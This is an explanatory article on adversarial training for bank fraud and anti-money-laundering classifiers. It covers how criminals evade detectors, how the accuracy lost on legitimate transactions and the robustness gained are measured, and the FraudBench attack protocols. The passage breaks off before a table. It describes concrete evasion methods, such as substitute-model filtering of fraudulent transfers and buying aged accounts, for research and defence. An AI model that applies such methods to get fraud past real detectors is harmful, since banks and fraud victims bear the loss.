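# Adversarial training for fraud and money-laundering classifiers: what it costs on legitimate transactions and what robustness it gains

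## How fraud and money-laundering classifiers are evaded and hardened

Banks, card networks and payment firms run classifiers on their transactions. A classifier is a statistical model that gives each transaction a score, usually an estimate of the probability that it is criminal. Criminals respond by changing how they transact so that their payments score like legitimate ones. One defence is adversarial training, in which the institution alters records of known crimes in ways a criminal might, keeps them labelled as crimes, and trains the classifier on them. A classifier trained this way is a hardened model, and one trained without the altered records is a standard model. Hardening usually makes a classifier harder to fool but somewhat worse on clean data, meaning data that nobody has altered to fool it. The size of both effects depends on how the scoring works, what the institution measures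 and how it generates the altered records.

### From a payment to a decision

The raw record of a €100 online card payment holds the amount, the currency, the time, a code for the merchant's line of business, the device and the method of authentication. Few classifiers work from these fields alone. *Explainability Solution Space* (Mestre, Albert and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical but representative European retail bank whose system turns such fields into 87 features. Some compare the place of the payment with the cardholder's home region. Others count the card's payments and add up its spending over the last hour, 24 hours and seven days, then compare the totals with that cardholder's habits. These features help the classifier distinguish an isolated €100 payment from one that is the card's ninth in an hour.

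These engineered features are calculated from the raw fields, which limits how an attacker can change them. *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (Melo, Bravo and colleagues, 2023), a study from the fraud-detection firm Feedzai, gives the example of a card with spending of 1,200 in the last hour, including the current payment of 100. If the payment drops to 50, the hourly sum becomes 1,150, but nobody outside the bank can edit the sum directly. A count of payments in the last 24 hours is even harder to manipulate, because moving it from 5 to 12 would require shifting the times of several other transactions, which would change other totals too.

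In the illustrative bank, the features go into 250 small decision trees. Each tree corrects some of the error left by the earlier ones, and their outputs add up to a fraud score. The whole process has to finish within 200 milliseconds. If the score is above a threshold, the system blocks the payment or queues it for an analyst, depending on the model's confidence and the sum at stake. *Trusted financial data for agentic commerce* (2026) describes a version with two thresholds, which approves payments that score below the lower one, declines those at or above the upper one, and sends those in between for review.

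Human investigators may examine a suspicious payment after it has gone through and block the card then (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023, *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*). An attacker therefore cannot be sure that an approved payment escaped notice.

### How money-laundering monitoring differs

Anti-money laundering (AML) monitoring also uses a score or a rule to raise alarms, but a bank officer then reviews each one and either dismisses it or reports it to the national financial intelligence unit. Jensen and Iosifidis (2023), in *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning*, note that an alarm may concern a transaction, an account or a whole client, since a single transfer seldom reveals laundering. Under traditional fixed rules, more than 98% of alarms can be false.

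Card fraud and money laundering differ more in their labels. Owners of stolen cards complain, so much card fraud eventually gets a firm label. Money laundering has no direct victim, and banks generally receive little feedback on the reports they file. Jensen and Iosifidis therefore define the positive label as "should be reported", which is a judgement of suspicion rather than proof of a crime. A laundering classifier that performs well on such labels is good at finding what bank officers would have reported. Laundering that officers have always missed counts as legitimate in both training and testing.

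### Measures of performance

The illustrative bank handles about 4.2 million payments a day, of which 0.08% are fraudulent. Mestre and colleagues give its model a recall of 0.83 and a precision of 0.71. Those figures imply 3,360 frauds a day, of which the model flags 2,789, along with 1,139 legitimate payments that it flags wrongly. The basic measures follow from these counts or from moving the threshold:

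- Recall is the share of criminal transactions that the model flags: 2,789 of 3,360, or 83%.
- Precision is the share of flagged transactions that are in fact criminal: 2,789 of 3,928, or 71%.
- The false positive rate is the share of legitimate transactions that the model wrongly flags: 1,139 of 4,196,640, or 0.027%.
- Partial AUC is the area under the curve of recall against false positive rate, counted only up to a low false positive rate such as 1%. Divided by the width of that strip, it equals the average recall within it: a model whose recall climbs in a straight line from 0.2 to 0.6 scores 0.40, and random guessing scores 0.005.
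- PR-AUC is the area under the curve of precision against recall: a model with a precision of 0.9 up to a recall of one half, and 0.3 beyond it, scores 0.60.

At the illustrative bank, a 1% false positive rate would mean about 42,000 wrongly flagged payments a day, more than twelve for every fraudulent one. That is why Melo and colleagues compute partial AUC only up to a 1% false positive rate. On real card payments, their standard model had a normalised partial AUC of 0.42 and a recall of 0.58 at that rate.

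Precision and PR-AUC also depend on the share of transactions that are criminal, even when the model's recall and false positive rate stay the same. In the Feedzai data, where 1.2% of payments are fraudulent, a recall of 0.58 at a false positive rate of 1% gives a precision of about 41%. At the bank's rate of 0.08%, the same model would have a precision of about 4%.

### Evasion attacks

An evasion attack changes a criminal transaction so that a trained classifier scores it as legitimate, without altering the classifier itself. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore places evasion at the deployment stage of a financial system, separate from poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the model's training data. Lunghi and colleagues consider poisoning less of a concern in card fraud, because outsiders generally have no access to the training set and even a large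 gang would struggle to inject enough transactions to shift a model trained on so many.

*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning via a Systematic Literature Review* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) gives the common formal definition of a successful attack. An altered version $x'$ of a record $x$ with true label $y$ succeeds if the classifier gives it a label other than $y$ and the distance between $x$ and $x'$ stays within a limit $\varepsilon$, called the attack budget. In the paper's example, a fraudulent transaction that the model would catch at 100 euros gets through at 101.

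The definition comes from image recognition, where a small distance means a picture that looks the same. Distance is a poor guide for financial records, because changing a single field, such as a loan applicant's status from "employed" to "unemployed", can change the meaning of the whole application. A feasible attack must therefore change only mutable features (inputs the attacker can change, such as the amount or the device), keep every value valid, and keep related fields consistent. The budget also makes more sense as a cost to the criminal than as a distance, though it is difficult to set realistically.

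Attackers also differ in how much they know about the model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, covers a range from white-box attacks, where the attacker has full knowledge of the model, to black-box attacks, where the attacker can do little more than submit inputs and observe the results. Some black-box attackers see the model's scores, while others see only its final decisions. Scores help considerably, because an attacker can tell from them whether an attempt came closer to passing, which is impossible from a refusal alone. Attackers may also build a substitute model and look for inputs that fool it, in the hope that these will fool the real one too.

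Most card fraudsters know little about the classifier and have few chances to query it. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier. That many queries are easy to send to an online image service, but each query to a bank requires a working stolen card, which the fraudster may lose. Lunghi and colleagues add that the same payment can score differently on two cards with different histories, and that people making payments cannot see some features, such as the number of recent frauds at a terminal. White-box attacks are still useful to defenders as a test of the worst case.

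Real evasion is often much cruder than the research literature assumes. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study in which researchers examined 4,600 pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images, without any optimisation. In an older example, money launderers split large sums into smaller ones because US banks must report every currency transaction above $10,000.

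### Adversarial training as a formula and as a loop

Adversarial training grew out of work on spam filtering and image recognition. Vassilev and colleagues trace adversarial examples for spam filters to 2004. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that barely visible changes to a picture could fool deep neural networks. They trained a network on a mixture of ordinary data and a continually replenished pool of altered examples, and compared this to hard-negative mining, the existing practice of retraining a model on the cases it gets wrong. Producing each altered example was slow. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made adversarial training practical by producing the examples in a single step.

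Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put it in the form that most later work uses, drawing on a tradition of robust optimisation that goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $x$ is a record and $y$ is its true label. The loss $L$ grows as the score moves away from the right answer, and $S$ is the set of changes within the attack budget. In the inner maximization, the attacker finds the permitted change $\delta$ that increases the loss most. In the outer minimization, the defender chooses parameters that make the average of these worst-case losses as small as possible. With no changes allowed, the formula reduces to ordinary training.

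Suppose a fraudulent payment scores 0.90. The usual logarithmic loss for a fraud is $-\ln(\text{score})$, which here is 0.11. One permitted change lowers the score to 0.40 and raises the loss to 0.92. Another lowers the score to 0.20 and raises the loss to 1.61. The inner maximum is 1.61, so the model trains on the version of the payment that scores 0.20.

Payments call for two adjustments. Honest customers have no reason to disguise their transactions, so only criminal records need a worst case. And the attacker changes raw fields, while the model works on engineered features. If $\phi$ is the step that computes the features and $y=1$ marks a crime, the objective becomes:

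$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[(1-y)\,L(\theta,\phi(x),0) \;+\; y \max_{\delta \in S(x)} L(\theta,\phi(x+\delta),1)\right]$$

A small value here is a strong result only for the changes in $S$. Lunghi and colleagues warn that training against one type of alteration typically does not guarantee robustness to another.

Nobody can solve this exactly for a realistic model, so in practice training alternates between attack and repair. The procedure of Melo and colleagues runs as follows:

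1. Train a standard model on unaltered records.
2. Take a share of the fraudulent training records and search, within the budget, for changes to the raw fields that lower their scores. Update the engineered features to match, exactly where possible and by estimate where recomputing them would take too long.
3. Put the altered records into the training set in place of the originals, with the label "fraud".
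4. Continue training. For a model made of decision trees, this means adding more trees.
5. Attack a separate validation set afresh, using the updated model, and measure partial AUC with and without the attack. Go back to step 2 until the model stops improving.

The label in step 3 is essential because the current model classifies the altered record as legitimate, and training on that classification would reinforce the mistake.

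The attack in step 2 depends on the type of model. A neural network has gradients, which give the direction in which a small change raises the loss fastest. Mądry and colleagues alter the example in that direction over several steps, then train on it as if it were ordinary data. Danskin's theorem, from optimisation, justifies this for smooth functions when the attack has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for their networks, but the loss under attack still fell steadily. A decision tree's output changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradients, and Melo and colleagues instead try out changes and check the score.

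Institutions can also choose how much weight to give the altered records. Goodfellow and colleagues weighted clean and altered examples equally. After comparing settings, Melo and colleagues attacked only 5% of the frauds in the training set.

### Making altered examples once or repeatedly

In one-off generation, a team attacks the standard model once, adds the altered records to its data, and retrains without returning to step 2. Repeated generation makes new examples as the model changes, which requires another run of the attack each time.

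The weakness of the one-off version is that an altered record exploits the errors of a particular model, and training changes those errors. Melo and colleagues expect an example made before training to be very different from one made afterwards. Goodfellow and colleagues measured a similar effect on handwritten digits. Their standard network misread 89.4% of the images altered to fool it, but only 40.9% of those made against a hardened network. However, old examples can still work after training. The hardened network misread 19.6% of the images made against the standard network, slightly more than the 17.9% of those made against itself.

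Regenerating the adversarial examples is not enough if the attack used to make them is weak. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on one-step attacks with large perturbations overfitted to those examples and had no resistance to a multi-step attack. A bank runs a similar risk if it trains a model on one batch of altered frauds and tests it on similar ones, because a good result may show only that the model can detect frauds altered in that way.

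*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) adds adversarial examples made against other models that are already trained and stay fixed, so some of the examples no longer depend on the model being trained. This works to the extent that attacks made against one model also work against another.

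## Measuring the accuracy lost on legitimate transactions

Clean accuracy loss is how much worse an adversarially trained model performs than the standard model on clean data when both have the same recall or the same false positive rate. These two numbers make up a model's operating point, which is set by its threshold. Comparing models means little unless one of the numbers is held fixed, because any classifier can improve one by worsening the other.

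Srivastava and Paul (2026), in *Agentic Commerce Bench*, ran into this problem when they tested fraud detectors for AI agents that make payments. On attacks visible in the agents' reasoning, a language model acting as judge caught 26% on average, and a set of hand-written patterns caught 20%. But the language model flagged 13.3% of honest sessions, while the patterns flagged none. They concluded that choosing between the two requires a figure for what each kind of error costs.

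### Two forms of the same loss

An institution can hold recall constant and count how many more legitimate customers the hardened model flags. Or it can hold the false positive rate constant and count how many more crimes the hardened model misses. Let $F_S(r)$ and $F_H(r)$ be the false positive rates that the standard and hardened models need to reach recall $r$, and let $R_S(f)$ and $R_H(f)$ be their recalls at false positive rate $f$. With $N_0$ legitimate and $N_1$ criminal transactions:

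$$\text{extra customers flagged} = N_0\,[F_H(r) - F_S(r)]$$

$$\text{extra crimes missed} = N_1\,[R_S(f) - R_H(f)]$$

Plotting recall (vertical axis) against the false positive rate (horizontal axis) at each threshold gives one curve per model. The first formula measures the horizontal gap between the two curves, and the second measures the vertical gap. Where the hardened model's curve lies below the standard model's, both gaps appear, but one can be large while the other is small. The curves can also cross, so the hardened model may lose accuracy on clean data at one operating point but not at another.

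Some papers fix a minimum recall, and others fix the false positive rate. *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction* (2017) picks the threshold with the highest precision among those with a recall of at least 0.89. *Turning the Tables* (2022), which introduced a set of bank-account fraud datasets, measures recall at a false positive rate of 5%. Clients typically limit the false positive rate because each wrongly flagged customer may move to another bank.

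### A worked example with a million transactions

Suppose a payment firm handles 1,000,000 transactions, of which 2,000 (0.2%) are fraudulent and 998,000 are legitimate. Its standard model has a recall of 58% at a false positive rate of 1%, the figures Melo and colleagues reported for theirs. The table compares this model with two possible hardened models.

| | Standard model | False positive rate of 1.2%, same recall | Same false positive rate, recall 5% lower |
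|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate payments flagged | 9,980 | 11,976 | 9,980 |
| Frauds caught | 1,160 | 1,160 | 1,102 |
| Frauds missed | 840 | 840 | 898 |
| Total alerts | 11,140 | 13,136 | 11,082 |
| Precision | 10.4% | 8.8% | 9.9% |

A rise in the false positive rate from 1% to 1.2% means that the classifier flags 1,996 more legitimate payments without catching any more fraud. The 5% fall in recall is relative, from 0.58 to 0.551, and means that the classifier misses 58 more frauds. A fall of five percentage points would raise that number to 100.

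The number of extra legitimate payments a firm must flag to catch one more fraud depends on how steep the curve of recall against false positive rate is at the operating point. The curve $R(f) = 0.58\,(f/0.01)^{0.38}$ fits both the 58% recall at a 1% false positive rate and the partial AUC of 0.42 that Melo and colleagues reported. If hardening lowers that whole curve by 5%, the firm has to raise its false positive rate to about 1.14% to catch the 58 frauds it would otherwise miss. It would then flag about 1,440 more legitimate payments, or roughly 25 for each of those frauds. On the same curve, the table's rise to a 1.2% false positive rate is equivalent to a fall in recall of nearly 7%, which is a larger loss than the 5% fall.

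The balance between missed fraud and false positives also depends on the fraud rate. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) uses a public card dataset in which 0.17% of transactions are fraudulent, close to the rate in the example. Fraud is much rarer on Pix, Brazil's instant-payment system. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) reports that customers contest 0.030% of Pix transactions and institutions accept 0.0056% as fraud. At 56 frauds per million transactions, a 5% relative fall in recall would let through fewer than two more frauds, while a rise in the false positive rate from 1% to 1.2% would still affect 2,000 customers.

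### What a fixed team of reviewers sees

A firm with a fixed number of reviewers can't choose freely between the two forms. Ratigan, Heuton and colleagues (2025), in *Partial VOROS*, work out the limits for alert systems, mainly in hospitals. If staff can handle $K$ alerts, recall and the false positive rate must satisfy:

$$N_1 r + N_0 f \le K$$

In the example, $K$ is 11,140. A model that used the whole allowance would have a false positive rate of 0.92% if it caught all 2,000 frauds and 1.12% if it caught none. The range is narrow because most of the alerts are false even when the model catches every fraud. The size of the review team therefore almost entirely determines the false positive rate, and the main effect of a weaker model is that it misses more fraud. Reviewers handle the same number of alerts, but legitimate payments replace some of the frauds in their queue.

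Some institutions limit alerts directly. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) describes a rule that caps alerts per 10,000 transactions and uses the threshold with the highest recall under the cap.

A firm that keeps recall at 58% without hiring more reviewers is worse off than one that raises its alert threshold. The hardened model in the middle column of the table raises 13,136 alerts, and the team can review 11,140 of them. If reviewers take alerts in order of arrival, about 15% go unread, including some 176 frauds. Raising the threshold until the alerts fit would drop the least suspicious ones first and lose only about 75 frauds, if the hardened model's curve has the same shape as the one above. Timing also matters on Pix, where a bank may hold a suspicious transfer for 30 minutes by day or 60 at night before the payment goes through. In a simulation by Zeimarani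 and colleagues, 52% of one rule's alerts expired before anyone reviewed them. Matching analysts' shifts to the hours when alerts arrive cut that to 2% with the same total staff time, so a firm's capacity also depends on when its reviewers work.

Where the system blocks payments automatically, no review queue limits the number of alerts, so the firm can maintain recall after adversarial training by blocking more of its customers' legitimate payments.

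### Why overall accuracy misleads

Accuracy is the share of all transactions that the model classifies correctly. In the example, the standard model makes 10,820 errors, so its accuracy is 98.9%. A system that flagged nothing would score higher, at 99.8%. *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions* (2022) rejects accuracy as a metric for the same reason. About 1% of the bank account applications in its data are fraudulent, so approving all of them would be about 99% accurate.

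The problem is worse when two models have different false positive rates. If a new model lowered the rate from 1% to 0.9%, it would classify 998 more legitimate payments correctly. It could then catch as few as 163 frauds, down from 1,160, and still have the higher accuracy.

*Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, University of Twente, 2026) uses about 396,000 real loans from the US peer-to-peer lender Lending Club. Borrowers failed to repay roughly a fifth of them. A default here corresponds to a fraud, and a good borrower whom the model labels a defaulter corresponds to a wrongly flagged customer.

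The team trained a logistic regression, a neural network and a transformer, each on clean data and on five mixtures of 80% clean and 20% altered records. Four of the mixtures used a single attack:

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the single-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues.
- Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the multi-step version that Mądry and colleagues used.
- DeepFool looks for the smallest change that carries a record across the model's decision boundary.
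- Salt-and-pepper noise pushes some values to their minimum or maximum.

The fifth mixture combined all four. The attacks could change only fields that an applicant might misreport, such as income, debt relative to income, and credit-card balances. On inputs scaled from 0 to 1, FGSM and PGD could move a value by up to 0.1. The team then tested every model on clean data and under each attack, using five-fold cross-validation. The neural networks gave these results on clean data:

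| Altered records in training | False positive rate | Recall on defaults | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 11.2% | 0.684 | 0.848 | 0.897 |
| PGD | 13.5% | 0.713 | 0.835 | 0.895 |
| Mixed | 13.8% | 0.719 | 0.834 | 0.899 |
| Salt-and-pepper | 16.6% | 0.758 | 0.819 | 0.898 |
| None (standard model) | 17.5% | 0.773 | 0.815 | 0.901 |
| DeepFool | 19.0% | 0.787 | 0.806 | 0.900 |

FGSM training raised the network's accuracy from 0.815 to 0.848 and reduced the share of good borrowers wrongly flagged from 17.5% to 11.2%. But recall on defaults fell from 0.773 to 0.684. In each test fold of about 62,600 loans, the FGSM-trained network flagged roughly 3,200 fewer good borrowers and missed roughly 1,100 more defaults. Accuracy counts those errors equally, but a lender that loses more than about three times as much on a missed default as on a rejected good borrower would be worse off with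 the more accurate network.

Niewzwaag and colleagues describe the trade-off on clean data as limited, and sometimes favourable, for the neural network and transformer. They point to the transformer, whose accuracy on clean data rose from 0.824 to 0.846 after FGSM training. However, its recall on defaults fell from 0.759 to 0.684.

### A moved threshold or a worse model

Recall may have fallen only because FGSM training made the network less likely to flag any borrower, so the fall doesn't show that the network became worse at telling defaulters from good borrowers. A lower tendency to flag would move the network to a new operating point on the same curve, without lowering the curve itself as worse discrimination would.

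The table mostly supports the second. Recall and the false positive rate rise together down the table, and no network beats another on both. AUC, which doesn't depend on any threshold, stays between 0.895 and 0.901. As a rough check, if the scores of defaulters and good borrowers followed normal distributions with the same spread, which is only an approximation, the standard network would catch about 68% of defaults at a false positive rate of 11.2%, close to the hardened network's 68.4%. A lender could probably have got the same result on clean data by raising the standard network's threshold.

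The size of the shift also varies. In the study's appendix, which averages over further cross-validation runs, FGSM training lowered recall from 0.765 to 0.711 and raised accuracy from 0.822 to 0.840. If a bank switches to an adversarially trained model but keeps its old cut-off score, recall can therefore drop by an amount that has little to do with the model's quality.

The same confusion arises with methods that give rare cases more influence in training, for instance by duplicating them, which is a form of resampling. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of one such method, cites a study of 1,566 clinical prediction models in which resampling exaggerated patients' risks and generally didn't rank patients more accurately. Tuning the threshold instead would have caught as many cases without distorting the probabilities. *Tipping the Balance* (2026) also notes that changing the threshold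 can often achieve the same gains in recall as resampling.

But a change in training can also make the model rank transactions less accurately, which no choice of threshold can fix. Wu (2026), in *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection*, gave frauds more weight in training and compared models at the same number of alerts. On simulated card payments, average precision, a measure similar to PR-AUC, hardly changed. On real online payments, it fell from 0.548 to 0.513, and the share of all fraudulent dollars found in the 1% of transactions ranked riskiest fell from 18.8% to 15.5%.

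### Matching the operating points

A steady AUC doesn't rule out a loss of accuracy on clean data, because AUC averages recall over all false positive rates, including those no bank would accept. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) proves that correcting one misordered pair of neighbouring scores raises AUC by the same amount wherever the pair sits in the ranking. Only pairs near the top affect a bank that reviews 1% of its payments. False positive rates below 1% make up a hundredth of the full range, so if average recall there falls from 0.42 to 0.40, AUC drops by just 0.0002. AUC fell twenty times as much in the Twente study, from 0.901 to 0.897, but that figure gives almost no indication of where on the curve the loss occurred.

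A model with a higher AUC can catch less laundering at the same precision. In the Rwandan mobile-money study, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.749 and a random forest had 0.695. With thresholds chosen to give about 90% precision, logistic regression caught 0.35% of the laundering and the random forest caught 3.3%.

Researchers can directly measure the accuracy lost on clean data by setting each model's threshold on clean validation data so that both models have the same false positive rate, then comparing their recall on a clean test set. They have to check that the rates still match on the test set, because a threshold seldom gives exactly the same rate on new data. Srivastava and Paul set their system to block 1% of honest sessions, but in three repetitions it blocked 0.9%, 1.9% and 1.5%. Differences of that size would obscure a loss in recall of 0.2 percentage points.

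For measuring recall, the number of frauds in the test set matters more than the number of transactions. With 2,000 frauds and a recall of 58%, the 95% margin of error on recall is about 2.2 percentage points, not far below the 2.9-point fall in the example. Running both models on the same frauds helps, because only the frauds they classify differently affect the difference in recall. Small benchmarks can't detect such a fall. Zeng and colleagues keep a tenth of the public card dataset to save computing time, and test on a fifth of that. Their test set contains about ten frauds, so each one changes recall by about ten percentage points.

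### When a model does better under attack

The Twente study contains a second warning, this time about the attacked results. The table compares the standard neural network with the one trained on FGSM examples:

| Test data | Standard: AUC | Standard: recall | FGSM-trained: AUC | FGSM-trained: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.901 | 0.773 | 0.897 | 0.684 |
| FGSM | 0.873 | 0.698 | 0.952 | 0.847 |
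| PGD | 0.872 | 0.697 | 0.954 | 0.854 |
| DeepFool | 0.878 | 0.751 | 0.891 | 0.629 |
| Salt-and-pepper | 0.855 | 0.748 | 0.852 | 0.665 |

The hardened network had a higher AUC under the attack it was trained on (0.952) than on clean data (0.897). It caught 84.7% of the defaulters who had disguised their applications, but only 68.4% of those who had not.

Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that FGSM and PGD apply a change of fixed size to a small set of fields, and the hardened network learns to recognise that shift as a sign of default. Their DeepFool results support this explanation. DeepFool makes the smallest change it can, which leaves no constant shift to recognise, and the network trained on it had almost the same AUC under DeepFool (0.901) as on clean data (0.900). The same pattern appeared when the team repeated the study on loans from another lender, Prosper, where an FGSM-trained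 network had an AUC of 0.705 on clean data and 0.811 under FGSM.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had found a similar effect in image classification ten years earlier, in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016). Their network, trained on FGSM examples, classified altered pictures more accurately than clean ones. They called this label leaking, because FGSM uses the true label to decide how to change a picture, and the change is simple enough for the network to recover the label from it. They advised against using FGSM to evaluate robustness.

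In their experiments the effect disappeared with multi-step attacks, but in the Twente study it persisted with PGD, probably because the Twente attacks altered only defaulters' records. The FGSM-trained network's false positive rate is 11.2% on clean data and under FGSM, PGD and DeepFool, so the good borrowers' records were unchanged. Any recognisable trace of tampering therefore identified a defaulter. Fraud tests also alter only the fraudulent records, but real criminals are unlikely to shift every field by the same amount.

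One way to catch this problem is to check whether recall under attack exceeds recall on clean data at the same threshold. It shouldn't, because leaving a record unchanged is always within the attack budget. Melo and colleagues' search never accepts a change that makes a fraud easier to catch, so their partial AUC under attack can't exceed the clean figure. The FGSM attack takes its step whether or not it helps the attacker. An AUC of 0.952 therefore measures how well the network detects that particular step, and a defaulter who left the record unchanged would get past the network about twice as often.

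## Measuring the robustness gained

Robustness gain is how much better a hardened model performs than the standard model when an attacker tries to evade both. Let $M(m, A)$ be the performance of model $m$ against attacker $A$, measured for example by recall at a fixed false positive rate or by PR-AUC. Then:

$$G(A) = M(\text{hardened}, A) - M(\text{standard}, A)$$

When comparing the standard and adversarially trained models, the attacker has to create new attacks against each one. Both models' thresholds should be set on clean data at the same false positive rate, since a bank can't tell in advance which payments a criminal has altered.

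The gain has no single value because it depends on what the attacker can change. If the attacker can't change anything, both models face clean data, and the gain is negative, equal in size to the accuracy lost through hardening. An attacker who can change everything without restriction can make a fraud identical to an honest payment, which no classifier can catch, so hardening gains nothing. Any benefit lies between these extremes.

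Measured robustness also depends on the attack algorithm. *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (2021) reports tests of models retrained on feasible altered records. On financial data, a version of PGD succeeded against the retrained model only 2.70% of the time, but MoEvA2, an evolutionary search, still succeeded 85.20% of the time. A bank that tested only with PGD would think its model was almost fully robust.

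Success rates like these can also mislead because they leave out the frauds that the model missed before the attack. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), for example, follows the common practice of attacking only records that the model classified correctly beforehand. Suppose a standard model catches 80 of 100 frauds on clean data, and an attack gets 40 of those through. The attack's success rate is 50%, and the bank still catches 40 frauds. A hardened model catches 60 on clean data, and the attack gets 24 of those through. The success rate has fallen to 40%, but the bank now catches only 36 frauds. Recall under attack counts all 100 frauds, so it shows the decline, from 40% to 36%.

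The same paper subtracts from the evasion rate the share of records whose classification changes under random noise of the same size. The remainder is the evasion due to the attacker's choice of direction. Without that control, a hardened model can appear to resist attackers when it has mainly become more stable under noise.

### Distance and expense as budgets

Most studies limit how far an attacker can move the inputs, but the same numerical limit can allow very different changes depending on how the inputs are scaled. The Twente study's limit of 0.1 was a tenth of each input's full range. FraudBench also used 0.1, but on inputs measured in standard deviations. If reported incomes ran from $0 to $500,000 with a standard deviation of $50,000, the Twente limit would allow a change of $50,000 and the FraudBench limit a change of $5,000.

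Neither limit reflects what a change costs a criminal. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, give the example of a fraudulent $200 payment. Raising the amount to $2,000 is a large change by any measure, yet a fraudster would be glad to make it. They therefore replace distance with the attacker's expense:

$$\max_{x' \in \mathcal{F}(x)} L(f(x'), y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(x, x') \le \varepsilon$$

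Here $\mathcal{F}(x)$ is the set of feasible versions of record $x$, $f$ is the classifier, and $c(x,x')$ is the total cost of the altered features. The budget $\varepsilon$ can be fixed or depend on the transaction's value. A fraudster who stands to gain $g(x)$ and wants a profit of at least $\tau$ will spend up to $g(x)-\tau$, so a $2,000 payment justifies spending more on alterations than a $20 one.

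They tried this on IEEE-CIS, a public set of about 590,000 online payments, and let the attacker change only the type of payment card, the email domain and the type of device. Their algorithm repeatedly makes whichever change improves the score most per dollar. Against three kinds of unhardened model, it succeeded on average 45% of the time with a budget of $10, 57% with $30 and 68% with no limit. About two-thirds of the evasions possible at any price therefore cost $10 or less.

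### What the attacker can change

An attack is feasible only if it leaves a valid record and the attacker can make the changes it requires. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) lists repayment amounts, transaction frequency, merchant category, device data and self-reported income as features that attackers can often manipulate. It lists date of birth and account age as immutable.

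Account age may not belong on that list. In *Robust Fraud Transaction Detection* (2026), a study with the Chinese payments company Ant Group, Tan, Zhao and colleagues report that fraudsters can buy accounts about six months old for around $42 and new ones for $21, so six months of account history costs about $21. They also report that when account prices rose, more than 60% of fraudsters stopped buying new accounts. A price therefore describes account age better than a label of "mutable" or "immutable". A list of features also can't capture some changes, such as a launderer routing money through different accounts.

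Infeasible adversarial examples are much easier to produce than feasible ones, but training on them does not always protect a model against realistic attacks. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi et al., 2022) tested this outside finance by training models on unrealistic examples and then attacking them with realistic ones. In botnet traffic detection, unrealistic examples hardened the model as well as realistic ones did. They helped a little in text classification and were of almost no use in malware detection, however many were added.

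The difference depended on whether the two kinds of attack moved records in the same direction and by a similar distance. In the malware case, the unrealistic attacks moved records in other directions and by much less. A bank can't assume that its data resembles the botnet case, so it needs to test with feasible attacks even if it trains on ones that take less computation.

### What the attacker knows

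Researchers who design attacks on tabular data make different assumptions about how much the attacker knows. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) counts 61 attacks in 53 papers: 32 black-box, 23 white-box and six that assume partial knowledge. Only five of the papers focus on finance.

Carminati, Santini and colleagues, in *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (2020), measured how much knowledge matters. They took real bank transfers, added synthetic frauds, and attacked six unhardened detectors, each of which flagged the most suspicious 1% of transactions. The attacker controlled only the amount and time of each transfer, and had seen at least a month of the victim's past transactions. The attack worked as follows:

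1. Train a substitute model on whatever data the attacker has.
2. Propose a transfer and work out the features it would produce, given the victim's history.
3. Run it through the substitute and discard it if the substitute flags it.
4. Send the transfers that pass.

In one scenario, the attacker aimed to make 20 transfers of €2,500 from each of 80 victims. An attacker who had no knowledge of the bank's model and used a substitute trained on older data got 63% of the transfers it sent past a random forest, and 100% past a logistic regression. Access to the bank's own training data hardly changed these figures, which became 57% and 99%. With an exact copy of the bank's model, the attacker could get every transfer it sent past the bank by not sending any that the copy flagged.

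White-box tests show each model's worst case, but the difference between the two isn't necessarily the gain against ordinary criminals. If most fraudsters know too little to do much damage to the standard model, hardening it can't prevent much damage.

Robustness measured per transaction can differ from robustness measured per victim. The random forest missed 63% of individual transfers but detected the attack on 93% of victims, because each victim's account sent many transfers and one alert is enough. A gain in recall per transaction can overstate or understate the money saved, depending on how quickly the bank freezes an account after an alert.

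### FraudBench and the order of filtering

FraudBench, which Zeng and colleagues released in August 2026, is the clearest test of how attack rules affect the results. It covers three fraud datasets and one of loan defaults. The team sampled 10% of each dataset and split the sample into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. The main target was a small neural network with two hidden layers. The main attack was CAPGD, a white-box version of PGD that adapts its steps. It took ten steps and could change each input by up to 0.1.

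The team ran the same attack on the same trained models under four sets of rules, or protocols:

- The unconstrained protocol lets the attack change anything within the budget, whether or not the result makes sense.
- The filtering protocol runs the same attack and then throws away every invalid record.
- The projection protocol repairs the record after each step, so the attack continues from a corrected version.
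- The masked protocol does the same but also freezes every feature that the attacker couldn't control.

The table gives the number of records that were valid and whose classification the attack changed, averaged over three runs, for the standard network.

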